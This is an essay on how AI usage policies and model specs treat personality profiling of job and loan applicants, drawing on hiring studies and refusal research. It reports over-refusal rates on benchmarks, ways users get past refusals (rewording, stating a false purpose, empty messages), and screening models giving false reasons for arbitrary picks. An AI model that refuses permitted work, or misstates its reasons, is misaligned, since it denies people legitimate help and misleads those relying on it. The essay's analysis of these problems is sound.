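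Google's revisions show the risk of reading these policies too literally. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* listed automated decisions about employment and finance as misuse and did not mention human supervision. The current version allows such decisions under supervision, but Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. A customer who took the old wording literally would have thought the rule stricter than Google did.

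### When advice counts as a decision

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) restrict the automation of high-stakes "actions", which they define to include any step that materially affects a person's consequential interests. If a chat model sorts forty letters and the recruiter reads only the top ten, that is such a step for the other thirty applicants. Most recruiters would say that the model only advises them. The 2025 version restricted "decisions" instead, so a recruiter could argue that a model that only sorted the letters had decided nothing.

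Google still uses the word "decisions" and doesn't define it, which leaves the argument open to its customers.

Anthropic's rules explicitly apply to recommendations, but they exempt internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. A recruiter could claim that a conscientiousness score is internal analysis and that the shortlist is the recruiter's own work. That claim is plausible if the score is one of many notes in an applicant's file. It is much weaker if the recruiter sorts applicants by score, because the sorted list is a ranking of candidates, which Anthropic names as high-risk.

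Lenders could make a similar argument. Anthropic's rules cover "a credit score or creditworthiness assessment" used to make loan decisions. A lender that asked Claude only for an impulsiveness score and fed it into its own credit model could say that Claude hadn't assessed anyone's creditworthiness. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *SCHUFA*. Anthropic isn't bound to read its policy that way, but lenders can't count on the argument working.

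Anthropic's 2026 usage policy applies its high-risk requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make one of these recommendations. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited the requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses, so an employer that ranked applicants for its own use, or bought the ranking from a vendor, might have thought itself exempt. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports the company's position that the duties are the same as before.

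### Who checks the reviewer

None of the three developers can easily tell whether a person reviewed the scores, because they can't see whether the recruiter reads the letters. They can monitor what customers type, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a mix of automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse.

The recruiter also has a reason to skip the review. At three minutes a letter, reading all forty takes two hours and reading the top ten takes half an hour. The score saves time only if the recruiter leaves some letters unread, and the recruiter then rejects those applicants without the review that Anthropic requires.

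Anthropic defines a qualified reviewer as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output "in that field", but for a trait score, the field could be recruitment or psychology. An experienced recruiter can check whether a letter supports the claim that the applicant has managed a budget. Checking whether the same letter supports a conscientiousness score of 3.8 is harder, and a psychologist would probably say that nobody can do it from one page.

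The duty to tell applicants has a similar weakness. Anthropic requires the customer to state clearly that AI was used, but not what it was used for. An employer could write "we use AI to help assess applications" and never mention personality. The policy also sets no deadline, so the applicant might find out only in the rejection email, too late to ask for another form of assessment.

If a developer catches a customer breaking the rules, it can issue a warning or withdraw access. Neither step gives a rejected applicant another chance, and an applicant without a contract with the developer generally can't enforce its policy. The customer could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. That model's developer may attach similar terms but can't see the requests.

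### Rules for the model itself

OpenAI's Model Spec, which is separate from its usage policies, sets out how its models should behave. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* (2026) reproduces part of an earlier introduction, which describes the usage policies as OpenAI's expectations of the people who use its products. A ban in the usage policies therefore doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will refuse.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. Care includes considering the people affected and following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

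These values conflict in the case of the forty letters. Faithfulness to the recruiter's intent is a reason to give the scores, and honesty is a reason to add that they barely predict job performance. Care for the applicants, and the professional norm that a hiring test needs evidence behind it, are reasons to suggest another method. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that suggest a compromise. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the choice to the user. Here the model would probably warn the recruiter and then give the scores, even though the usage policy appears to forbid the recruiter to ask for them.

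The Model Spec's privacy rules don't clearly settle the matter. Mowshowitz reports that its highest level of rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law. But the recruiter already has the letters, so a score doesn't expose anything the applicants wrote. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, summarises an earlier version that restricted sensitive personal data but let models transform it, for example by translating a document the user had supplied. Inferring a trait goes beyond transforming the data because it adds a claim about the writer that the letter doesn't contain.

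Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a fair concern here, since a recruiter's request for a personality profile looks much like any other request to summarise documents. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, so Claude's answer may be even harder to predict from the text alone.

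A published rule isn't evidence of how a model behaves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What models have done

Chat models supplied trait scores when researchers asked for them, as they did for the 555 interviews, and the research on inference accuracy depended on this. But the researchers were studying volunteers, and a model might respond differently to a recruiter deciding whom to reject.

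*You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) studies something closer to a hiring decision. Fu and Shi had 12 models answer, as applicants, a personality questionnaire that technology companies use to choose software engineers. Each model rated its agreement with statements such as "I keep the promises I make" from 1 to 9. Fu and Shi then compared the ratings with reference answers representing what the company wanted.

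In 11 of the 12 cases, the models' answers had a root-mean-square error of more than 2 points against the reference answers. This error is a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. The result is poor, since answering 6 to everything would have given an error of only about 1.9 points on the first 78 statements. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an error of 1.6 points and a correlation of 0.78 with the reference answers. Most of the others had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

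The models went wrong mainly by agreeing too much. The reference answers were 9 for keeping promises but only 3 for "I long for success" and 4 for having a strong sense of curiosity. Most models hardly distinguished between the statements the company wanted applicants to accept and those it wanted them to reject. They weren't just picking high numbers, because the pattern held when the scale was reversed so that 1 meant agreement.

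These results seem to contradict Phillips and Robie, who found that GPT-4 could outscore students on a personality test. The tests may reward different things. A model that describes a generic ideal worker will score well if the employer wants that kind of worker and badly if the employer wants something unusual. The models' answers also correlated with one another, mostly above 0.7. If all of an employer's applicants used chat models, their personality results could be nearly identical.

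Fu and Shi also had nine models act as hiring managers, reading completed questionnaires and recommending whom to hire. All nine did so, and none rejected anyone. Seven recommended the candidate with the reference answers only "with reservations", although these were supposed to be the answers the company wanted. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, so an employer that followed their advice would pass a bias audit but learn nothing about its applicants.

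The study supports only limited conclusions because it used one questionnaire and two human volunteers, asked each model only once, and tested models that are now old. It reports that every model "failed", meaning that the models' answers were far from the reference, not that a company rejected them. The study wasn't designed to measure refusal, but all nine models agreed to judge job applicants by their personality answers, which suggests that refusal wasn't the normal response in 2025.

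Small changes in a request can alter a model's judgment of applicants. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the effect of a man's name and pronouns depended partly on whether the prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Wording might affect refusals just as much, but none of these studies was designed to count refusals. None tested how a model profiles loan applicants for a lender.

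### How to measure refusals

A useful test would give each model the same texts and vary only the reason for the request. Researchers could write 50 fictional cover letters and 50 fictional loan requests, which would avoid profiling real people, and ask for scores in several ways:

- with no purpose given ("Rate this writer's conscientiousness from 1 to 5")
- for hiring, with the recruiter stating that low scorers won't get an interview
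- for lending, with the score affecting the interest rate
- in terms of the job ("Does this letter give an example of meeting a deadline?")
- in terms of health ("Does this writer seem anxious or depressed?")
- by the writer, asking about their own letter.

The request about deadlines and the one from the writer are controls, because a model that refused everything would look cautious on the hiring requests but be useless to a recruiter asking a sensible question.

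Two people who don't know which model wrote an answer should sort it into one of four groups: a plain score, a score with a warning, an offer of a different method, or a refusal. Counting only refusals would miss the differences among the other three. Researchers should then push back, for example by replying that the score is only advice or that the legal department has approved it, and record how many models give in.

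The test needs about 290 answers for each kind of request to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 30%. Fifty letters with six wordings each would give 300 answers, but more letters would be better because answers about the same letter aren't fully independent. If a model never refused in 300 independent attempts, its true refusal rate would very likely be below about 1%.

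The refusal rate for a single request could make a model look more protective than it is. If a model refuses 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, a recruiter who asks three times has only a 2.7% chance of being refused every time. Researchers should therefore also report how often users who keep asking get the score.

They should also check whose letters the model refuses to score. If it refuses one letter in ten, the recruiter would have about four applicants without a score and might put them at the bottom of the list. If the model refuses more often when a letter mentions illness, because the subject seems sensitive, disabled applicants could lose interviews.

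## What should a model do when someone asks for a personality profile?

Counting refusals can't show whether a model behaves well until someone decides which requests it should refuse. A developer could have the model help with any lawful request and state the limits of its answer, or refuse all trait profiling for decisions about people. The developer could also have the model decide case by case, based on the evidence behind the score, the user's role and what happens to the person scored.

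### Helping with any lawful request

The law allows employers to buy a conscientiousness questionnaire and rank applicants by it, so a model that refused to discuss the results would be stricter than the law. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject "refuse-if-in-doubt" help and want the model to treat users as intelligent adults.

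Refusing also doesn't stop recruiters from judging character, since they form impressions even without a score. In the Monash experiment, recruiters were worse than the AI tool at predicting who would find a new job. A recruiter who is refused can turn to an open-weight model, which may supply the scores without comment, or to a vendor that promises accuracy. A model that gave the scores and explained how little they predict would leave the recruiter better informed.

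However, a warning to the recruiter doesn't stop the errors from harming applicants. A recruiter who sees "these scores are unreliable" above a sorted list of forty names can still use the ranking.

The nurse's loan application is the hardest case for this policy. US credit rules allow an unvalidated impulsiveness score, so the model would compute one from her bank records and attach a caution she never sees. A model also can't easily tell what is lawful. Ranking letters by agreeableness is legal in much of the United States but probably breaks data protection law in Spain, and the recruiter may not mention a country.

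### Refusing all trait profiling

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the best argument for refusing by default. They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight, including HireVue's hiring platform and Upstart, a US lender. Among the seven flaws they describe, three apply directly to trait scores:

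- The system predicts something easier to measure than what the organisation cares about. A trait score is a guess at a questionnaire result, which is itself a weak guide to performance.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning.
- People need a way to contest decisions, but a proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation saved.

A wrong answer from a chat model usually harms the user who asked, but a wrong personality profile harms the applicant, who isn't in the conversation to mention night shifts or an illness that would explain the data.

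The model can't check the user's account either. A recruiter can type that the applicants consented or that a psychologist will review the scores. Such statements do change what models do. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested requests to set up AI experiments. When the user said the experiment wasn't for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51%, and the Chinese model Kimi's rose from 13–18% to 55%. Those requests were very different from asking for a personality profile, but the results suggest that users could learn which purpose to state to avoid a refusal.

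A total ban would stop a model from helping an employer check whether its existing personality test passes Black applicants less often than white ones. Refusing to help with that check protects nobody and could leave a discriminatory test in use. Wang and colleagues let developers justify a system by showing how it avoids the flaws, so they stop short of a total ban. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the score, and someone using a validated questionnaire can sometimes meet it.

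### The same error at many employers

A chat model may give the same letter much the same score wherever the applicant sends it. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that even different systems will tend to reject the same people if they share components, such as an underlying language model.

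Suppose ten employers each receive forty letters, score them with the same model and read the top ten. An applicant whose letter scores in the middle of all letters gets read only if at least 30 of the other 39 score lower. If the model always gives the letter the same score, the chance that a given employer reads it is about 0.05%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 0.5%. If each employer picked ten letters at random, the chance that at least one would read it is 94%. Real scores vary a little, and employers word their requests differently, so the actual gap between the model and random selection would be smaller.

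The best real evidence comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose online games measure characteristics such as risk-taking, trust and altruism. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed its recommendations on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" every time, more than chance would produce. By contrast, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 made-up applications to large US companies and found rejections consistent with employers deciding independently.

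Part of the effect came from Pymetrics reusing a person's game results for 330 days and using 42 of its models for more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so some people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates.

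Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, offer the best reply to the objection that a shared algorithm would lead every employer to reject the same people. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without work. An applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another, because once the first employer hires its top choice, the runner-up moves to the top of the next employer's list. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias may be easier to find in one shared algorithm than in many.

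This is a good answer to the claim that shared software creates unemployment, but a less convincing defence of an inferred trait score. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports the view of the philosophers Creel and Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even when overall accuracy is high. Hedden and Raghavan respond that candidates differ in merit, so they needn't all have similar chances. That response works only if the ranking tracks merit. A score that correlates with performance at 0.05 explains only 0.25% of the variation in performance, so the people it shuts out are nearly a random group.

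Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm can waste information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that each hire one person, using either their own judgment or a more accurate shared ranking. Each firm can do better by choosing the shared ranking, yet the two hires can be worse on average than if both had used their own judgment, because firms that judge separately make separate mistakes. Combining several algorithms into one could recover much of the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

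The monoculture argument also applies to refusals. If a model needlessly refuses to check a test for bias, it does so at thousands of employers at once, so a blanket ban would spread mistakes just as widely.

### A short procedure

That leaves deciding case by case, which needs a method simple enough to use on one typed request. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest questions that organisations should discuss before building a predictive tool. A chat model could use a much shorter list:

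1. Who is the user profiling, and does that person know?
2. Would the score come from a questionnaire, or from something like a letter or a bank statement?
3. Does a decision about the person follow?
4. Has anybody shown that this kind of score predicts this outcome for similar people?
5. Can the person see the result and contest it?

If no decision depends on the profile, the model can usually help and explain how uncertain the answer is. If a decision does depend on it, the model should produce a trait score only if there is evidence for that use and the person being scored knows about the score and can challenge it. A developer's own rules may be stricter, as OpenAI's appear to be.

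Users rarely supply all this information, but if someone uploads forty cover letters and asks the model to rank them, the purpose is clear. If the purpose is unclear and would change the answer, the model should ask one question. If a user says the employer has validated the score, the model can ask how many people the study covered, what outcome it used and what correlation it found. An employer that has run a study can supply these details quickly.

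Someone determined to lie about their purpose will get past this procedure. Only a total ban would stop them, and it would also turn away everyone with a good reason to ask. The model can limit the harm by giving only what the stated purpose requires. A researcher needs a table of anonymous scores with error ranges, and an applicant needs comments on a draft. Neither is much use to a recruiter who wants a shortlist.

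Case-by-case judgment is also less predictable than a rule. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment, but they favour firm rules where mistakes are severe, judgment is unreliable or flexibility invites manipulation. Requests to guess an applicant's mental health, or to infer someone's character from their face for a decision, meet those conditions, so a model should refuse them whatever reason the user gives.

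The table applies the procedure to eight common requests.

| Request | Does the person know? | Does a decision follow? | Evidence for this use | Can they contest it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank cover letters by conscientiousness | No | Yes | Very weak | No | Offer a rubric instead |
| Read traits from a photograph or video | Rarely | Usually | Very weak | No | Refuse if a decision follows |
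| Infer impulsiveness from bank data | No | Yes | Very weak | No | Calculate affordability instead |
| Summarise a validated questionnaire report | Yes | Often | Depends on the job | Sometimes | Help, with error ranges |
| Compute a test's validity and pass ratios | Usually | About the test | The request produces it | Not relevant | Help |
| Analyse consenting research participants | Yes | No | The study may produce it | They can withdraw | Help |
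| Show applicants how they come across | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes | Help |
| Score applicants in an automated pipeline | Often not | Yes | Usually missing | Rarely | Give no trait score, alert a person |

### Letters, faces and bank records

The model should decline to rank the forty cover letters by conscientiousness, because the ranking would put the better performer of two applicants first only about 51.5% of the time. It could reply, "A cover letter can't show how conscientious someone is, and this ranking would be little better than a random order. If you send me the job description, I'll help you write criteria and find the evidence for them in each letter."

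For an office manager's job, the criteria might be meeting deadlines, running a budget and handling complaints. On each, a letter could get 0 for no evidence, 1 for a bare claim and 2 for a specific example. The model should quote the sentence that supports each mark so that the recruiter can check it quickly.

A request to judge candidates from video clips should get a shorter answer: "I don't judge people's character from how they look or sound. I can help you write a set of questions to ask every candidate and a guide for marking the answers." Scores from faces and video can change if a candidate wears glasses or sits in front of a bookshelf, and in the EU the request may also break the ban on inferring emotions. The model can still describe how a character in a film comes across, or tell users what impression their own profile picture gives.

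If a lender uploads the nurse's bank records, the model could say: "Spending is a poor guide to impulsiveness. I can work out her regular income, fixed costs and lowest monthly balance, and list any missed payments." Those figures are directly relevant to whether she can repay, though the lender still has to test whether they predict default among its customers.

### Requests that deserve help

An applicant who completed a validated questionnaire at least knows about the test, and the manager will read the report with or without a model. The model can make a misreading less likely by explaining the score's margin of error. If the report puts Sam at the 35th percentile for conscientiousness and the test's reliability is 0.8, the model could say, "Allowing for the test's error, Sam could be anywhere from about the 10th to the 69th percentile, so I wouldn't treat this as a low score. You could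 ask Sam about a project with a tight deadline." It shouldn't recommend hiring or rejecting Sam on the report alone, or suggest that a low emotional stability score is a sign of illness.

The model should help fully with validity and pass ratios, and should ask for the number of people who applied and passed in each group, separately for each job and without names. Separate figures matter because overall figures can hide adverse impact in particular jobs. The pymetrics models passed 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a comfortable ratio of 0.90, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, after allowing for the gaps expected by chance across hundreds of positions. If the test fails, the model can try other cut-offs or weightings and show how each affects the pass ratio and the validity.

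A model should refuse to give trait scores to a recruiter, but it can give them to researchers studying consenting participants, because nobody gains or loses a job. A useful reply would be, "I'll score each transcript twice and report how far the scores differ. Do you also have questionnaire results, so we can check whether my scores are accurate?" The researchers should remove names before scoring, record which model they used and promise participants that no employer will see the scores.

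Applicants who ask how they come across are profiling themselves, so they can reject a comment they think is wrong. Feedback on the draft is more useful to them than a trait score because it points to something they can quickly fix: "You mention three projects but not how any of them ended, so a reader may wonder whether you finish things." If an applicant instead asks for answers that would pass an employer's personality test, the model should explain how such tests work but not fill one in, because applicants who fake their scores take jobs from people who answered honestly.

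### Scores inside an automated pipeline

In an automated hiring system, the request may come from software that sends each application to the model to get a number back. No recruiter would read a caution from the model, and software may reject the applicant a second later. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment AI in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) and found none that showed software could safely make final employment decisions on its own.

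An ordinary refusal could hurt the applicant, because the system might treat a missing score as zero. The model should mark the field "not scored" and add a note that a person will see: "This letter doesn't support a trait score. Please send the application to a reviewer." It should handle every application in the batch the same way. If the system allows it, the model can return the rubric evidence instead.

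### Testing the rubric

Language models also make judgments when they mark letters or CVs against a rubric, and those judgments need testing too. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote CVs for real job advertisements. They started with a CV that met every requirement, then removed some required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version was better. Nine models chose between the two versions or declared a tie.

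When the CVs differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models chose the better candidate at least 95% of the time. The models did worse when the CVs differed by only one. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs, GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, and the small GPT-4o Mini in only 50% to 59%.

For the typical model, 93% of mistakes were ties it shouldn't have declared, and only 7% were choices of the worse candidate. For GPT-5, about a tenth were choices of the worse candidate. If that share held for the closest pairs, GPT-5 would have picked the wrong person in only one or two pairs per hundred. An employer can therefore make the method much safer by not requiring the model to name a winner, and by having a person read both CVs whenever it declares a tie.

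The models did worse when the two candidates were equally qualified. Most of them picked one anyway in more than 10% of pairs, and some gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the layouts were similar. Candidates other than white men benefited more often from these arbitrary choices when the CVs mentioned race or gender explicitly.

The models also judged differences in soft skills, such as passion or curiosity, less accurately than differences in educational credentials (81% compared with 85%). A rubric that includes "shows curiosity" therefore brings back part of the problem with judging personality. Accuracy fell by about nine points on real CVs from an online forum. Castleman and colleagues call good results on their test necessary but not sufficient, because they had no data on job performance. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

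*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study by the vendor Eightfold, tested general-purpose models against real hiring outcomes. The models received about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and contact details removed, and six written criteria such as relevant experience and skills. They scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 74% to 77% of the time. "Successful" meant reaching an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so the result mainly measures the models' agreement with recruiters.

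The prompt told the models in capital letters to ignore race and other protected characteristics, yet eight of the nine general models had a lowest racial pass ratio below 0.8, and the worst was 0.64. Eightfold's own product did better on both accuracy and fairness, but Eightfold has an interest in that result. Employers may also have seen the product's scores when they chose whom to interview, which would make it look better than it is. Some of the lowest ratios are uncertain because they came from small groups, but an employer that uses a rubric still has to check its pass rates.

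It should also check whether the marks depend on presentation. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models that ranked candidates' competence more accurately weren't necessarily more stable when only a CV's presentation changed. The recruiter can test this by rewording a few letters and having the model mark them again.

### What refusing costs, and how users get round it

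Over-refusal hurts people who have good reasons to ask. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. A model that reacts to words like "personality" and "applicants" could easily refuse an employer who is checking a personality test for bias.

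Some users end the conversation when a model refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public chat logs in which the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered nearly identical prompts. For about half the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other half showed no clear effect. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, the models were old, and a safety filter had scored the prompts as risky, so the figures for recruiters could be quite different.

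Other users try again. In one group of GPT-3.5 users in Kireyev's data, 78% of non-empty replies after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Many of these users also sent an empty message, which made the model answer again, often with the content it had just refused to give.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different kinds of response. Partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the study defined partial compliance as deliberately vague, with no statement that the model was holding back. A recruiter might mistake a vague profile for a real one, so the model should say openly what it won't do and then offer the rubric.

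The rubric also makes rewording less of a problem. A recruiter who can't get a conscientiousness ranking may ask who seems "reliable" or "a good culture fit", and the model should treat those as the same request. If the recruiter instead asks which letters describe a project finished on time, that is a better question, and the model should answer it. If a recruiter pastes one letter into each conversation and asks for comments on "my" writing, a model that sees only that letter can't detect the workaround, though the developer might notice forty such requests from one account.

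### What the deployer has to do

A model can't tell whether anyone reads its cautions or what happens to the applicant afterwards. The organisation that uses it on applicants has to take on that work:

- Tell applicants before they apply what the software will assess and what material it will use.
- Compare scores with later performance or repayment, and don't let the software reject anyone until that comparison supports it.
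- Check pass rates for each job.
- Give applicants another way to be assessed, and name a person who can change the result.
- Leave reviewers enough time to read the applications that the model marked low or couldn't score.

Zhao and Wei's review gives a reason not to rely on a vendor's accuracy figure for the second item. A good result on the vendor's private records shows that the software does that task well, but it doesn't prove that the employer will hire better people. A small employer without enough staff to run its own study can use the rubric to organise its reading and leave every rejection to a person.

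The deployer also has to repeat these checks whenever the model changes. A developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, and a prompt that used to produce ties and quotations could start producing confident rankings. Running about fifty old applications with agreed marks through each new version before it scores anyone would take an afternoon and catch the most obvious changes.
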